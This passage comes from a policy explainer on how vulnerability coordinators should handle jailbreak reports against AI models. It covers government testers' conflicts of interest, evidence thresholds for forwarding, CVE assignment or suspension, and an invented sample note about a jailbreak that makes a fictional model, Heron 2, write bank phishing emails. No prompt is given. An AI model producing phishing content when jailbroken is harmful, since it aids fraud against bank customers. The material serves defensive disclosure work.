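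A separate section of the order lets vendors voluntarily give the government their most capable models to test for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, under confidentiality and non-disclosure terms. The government assesses the models' cyber abilities through a classified process. It could find flaws this way, but the section sets up no channel for outsiders to report flaws after release, and a coordinator could hardly cite a classified result in a public note.

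### When the tester can also restrict the model

A government is usually neither the reporter nor the vendor, so it meets the wording of CERT/CC's rule. It may also have better access and more specialists than anyone else. But a coordinator is supposed to have no stake in the answer, and a government that has suspended a model, or is considering it, has one. It has a reason to find the flaw serious, which would justify its decision, rather than trivial, which would embarrass it. In the Fable 5 dispute, CAISI belonged to the department that imposed the export controls and later lifted them.

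The NSA gathers intelligence as well as protecting systems, so it might have a reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Vendors could also become less willing to share their records with a tester whose report might take their product off the market.

CNAS partly addresses this concern by writing that its process "would not make decisions for the government" and would only give it a reliable assessment of the threat. Separating the testers from the officials who decide would help, especially if the testers committed to their methods before seeing the case and published their results regardless of the outcome. But the testers would not be neutral if those officials controlled their budget or had to approve publication.

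The coordinator can treat a government's result much as it treats a vendor's. A department that has suspended a model has an interest in finding the jailbreak dangerous, so if it finds the jailbreak harmless, that finding deserves considerable weight. If the department finds the jailbreak dangerous, the coordinator should ask for the trial counts, the comparison models and the grading rule, and try to get a second team to repeat the test. If the government won't release those details, the coordinator can attribute the conclusion to the government in its note without counting it as independent confirmation. The same applies to the European Commission, which can restrict a model's sale and fine its vendor.

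Being part of a government is less of a problem for a CSIRT if another authority holds the power over models. The CSIRT should still disclose this arrangement in the note, and if its own ministry is a party to the case, someone outside the government should do the testing.

### How much evidence each decision needs

A coordinator can usually decide what to do next without fully accepting or rejecting a report, and some decisions need much less evidence than others. Suppose a step has downsides worth C whether or not the report is true, and prevents harm worth H if it is true. If the report has probability p of being true, the step is worthwhile when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

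In a hypothetical example, forwarding a report might cost $200 in staff time and prevent $20,000 of harm if the report is true, so a 1 percent chance that it is true would be enough to justify forwarding it. Suspending a popular model for a few days might cost $10 million and prevent $12.5 million of harm, so the report would need an 80 percent chance of being true.

If the possible harm were $1 billion, a 1 percent chance that the report is true would be enough to justify the same suspension. This is the best argument for acting on thin evidence when a jailbreak might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. But H includes only the harm that the suspension would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another model, H may be less than $10 million, and even certainty about the report would not justify the suspension. A coordinator therefore needs evidence of consequence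 to calculate H, and should usually test that claim first when considering a suspension.

| Decision | Evidence that should normally be enough | What may stay unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the report to the vendor | The original prompt, one saved output, and a claim that would matter if true | All four claims |
| Assign a CVE identifier | One success that a person has read, or the vendor's confirmation, and good reason to think that the output breaks a rule | Success rate and consequence |
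| Publish a vulnerability note | Dated trial counts for a named version, and a chance for the vendor to respond | Consequence, and the origin of the reporter's own output |
| Urge the vendor to suspend a model or feature | Successes by two separate teams, and a specialist's finding that the output gives people a serious new ability or exposes real data | The exact success rate |

Assigning an identifier requires fairly little evidence because its main purpose is to give everyone the same name for a problem. The CVE rules favour assigning one in unclear cases, although the vendor still has the first right to assign it.

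These levels can be lower in an emergency. If criminals are already using a jailbreak, the coordinator can publish a warning before it has finished its trials, as long as it labels the claims it hasn't checked. If a chatbot seems to be showing patients' records to strangers, one record recognised by the patient or the hospital is enough to ask the vendor to switch off the feature while it investigates, because waiting for a second leak would harm another patient.

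A coordinator can request a suspension but can't order one, and it should first look for a narrower measure. CNAS lists several responses short of closing a model to the public, including patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and restricting access to people with a verified identity. A narrower measure has a lower C, so it needs less evidence. The coordinator should make any request privately at first, because a public call to suspend a model would alert attackers to a flaw worth looking for.

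### A sample entry for a vulnerability note

The entry below is invented, as are the vendor, Northlight, and its model, Heron 2.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reported behaviour | A jailbreak gets Heron 2 to write phishing emails in the name of a real bank. The model refuses the same request in plain words. |
| Version and access | Snapshot heron-2-0901 through Northlight's API; ordinary paid account; default settings; no substitute model |
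| First test | 5 October 2026, before the coordinator told Northlight: 12 of 60 trials succeeded (95% interval: 11% to 32%) |
| Second team | 7 October 2026, from another country: 9 of 60 trials succeeded |
| Retest by the coordinator | 16 November 2026: 1 of 60 trials succeeded (95% interval: 0.04% to 9%) |
| Grading | Two people read every output. A success names the bank and asks the recipient for login details. |
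| Origin | Confirmed for the tests, from full API responses. Not confirmed for the reporter's screenshot. |
| Recurrence | Confirmed on all three dates |
| Violation | Confirmed. The model card states that Heron 2 refuses to write phishing emails. |
| Consequence | Not confirmed. No specialist has compared the emails with what other models write. |
| Vendor's statement | Northlight says that it mitigated the problem on 2 November. It has not said what it changed. |
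| Unknown | Classifier version on each date; whether Northlight's chat app behaves in the same way |
| Status | Affected on 5 October, 7 October and 16 November 2026 |

If nothing had changed between the coordinator's two tests, a drop from 12 successes to one or none would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The coordinator can therefore write in the note that the success rate has probably fallen, but not that the flaw is fixed, because one trial still succeeded.

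Giving the status a date avoids the confusion in CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks, where "Not Affected" could mean several things. The machine-readable version should also list heron-2-0901 as "known affected".

The entry leaves out the jailbreak. To let others check the result later, the coordinator can publish a checksum of a file that contains the prompt and random text. The random text stops people from guessing short prompts until one matches the checksum. The coordinator can give the file to qualified testers under an embargo, and anyone who receives it can recalculate the checksum to confirm that the file contains the same prompt the coordinator tested on 5 October.
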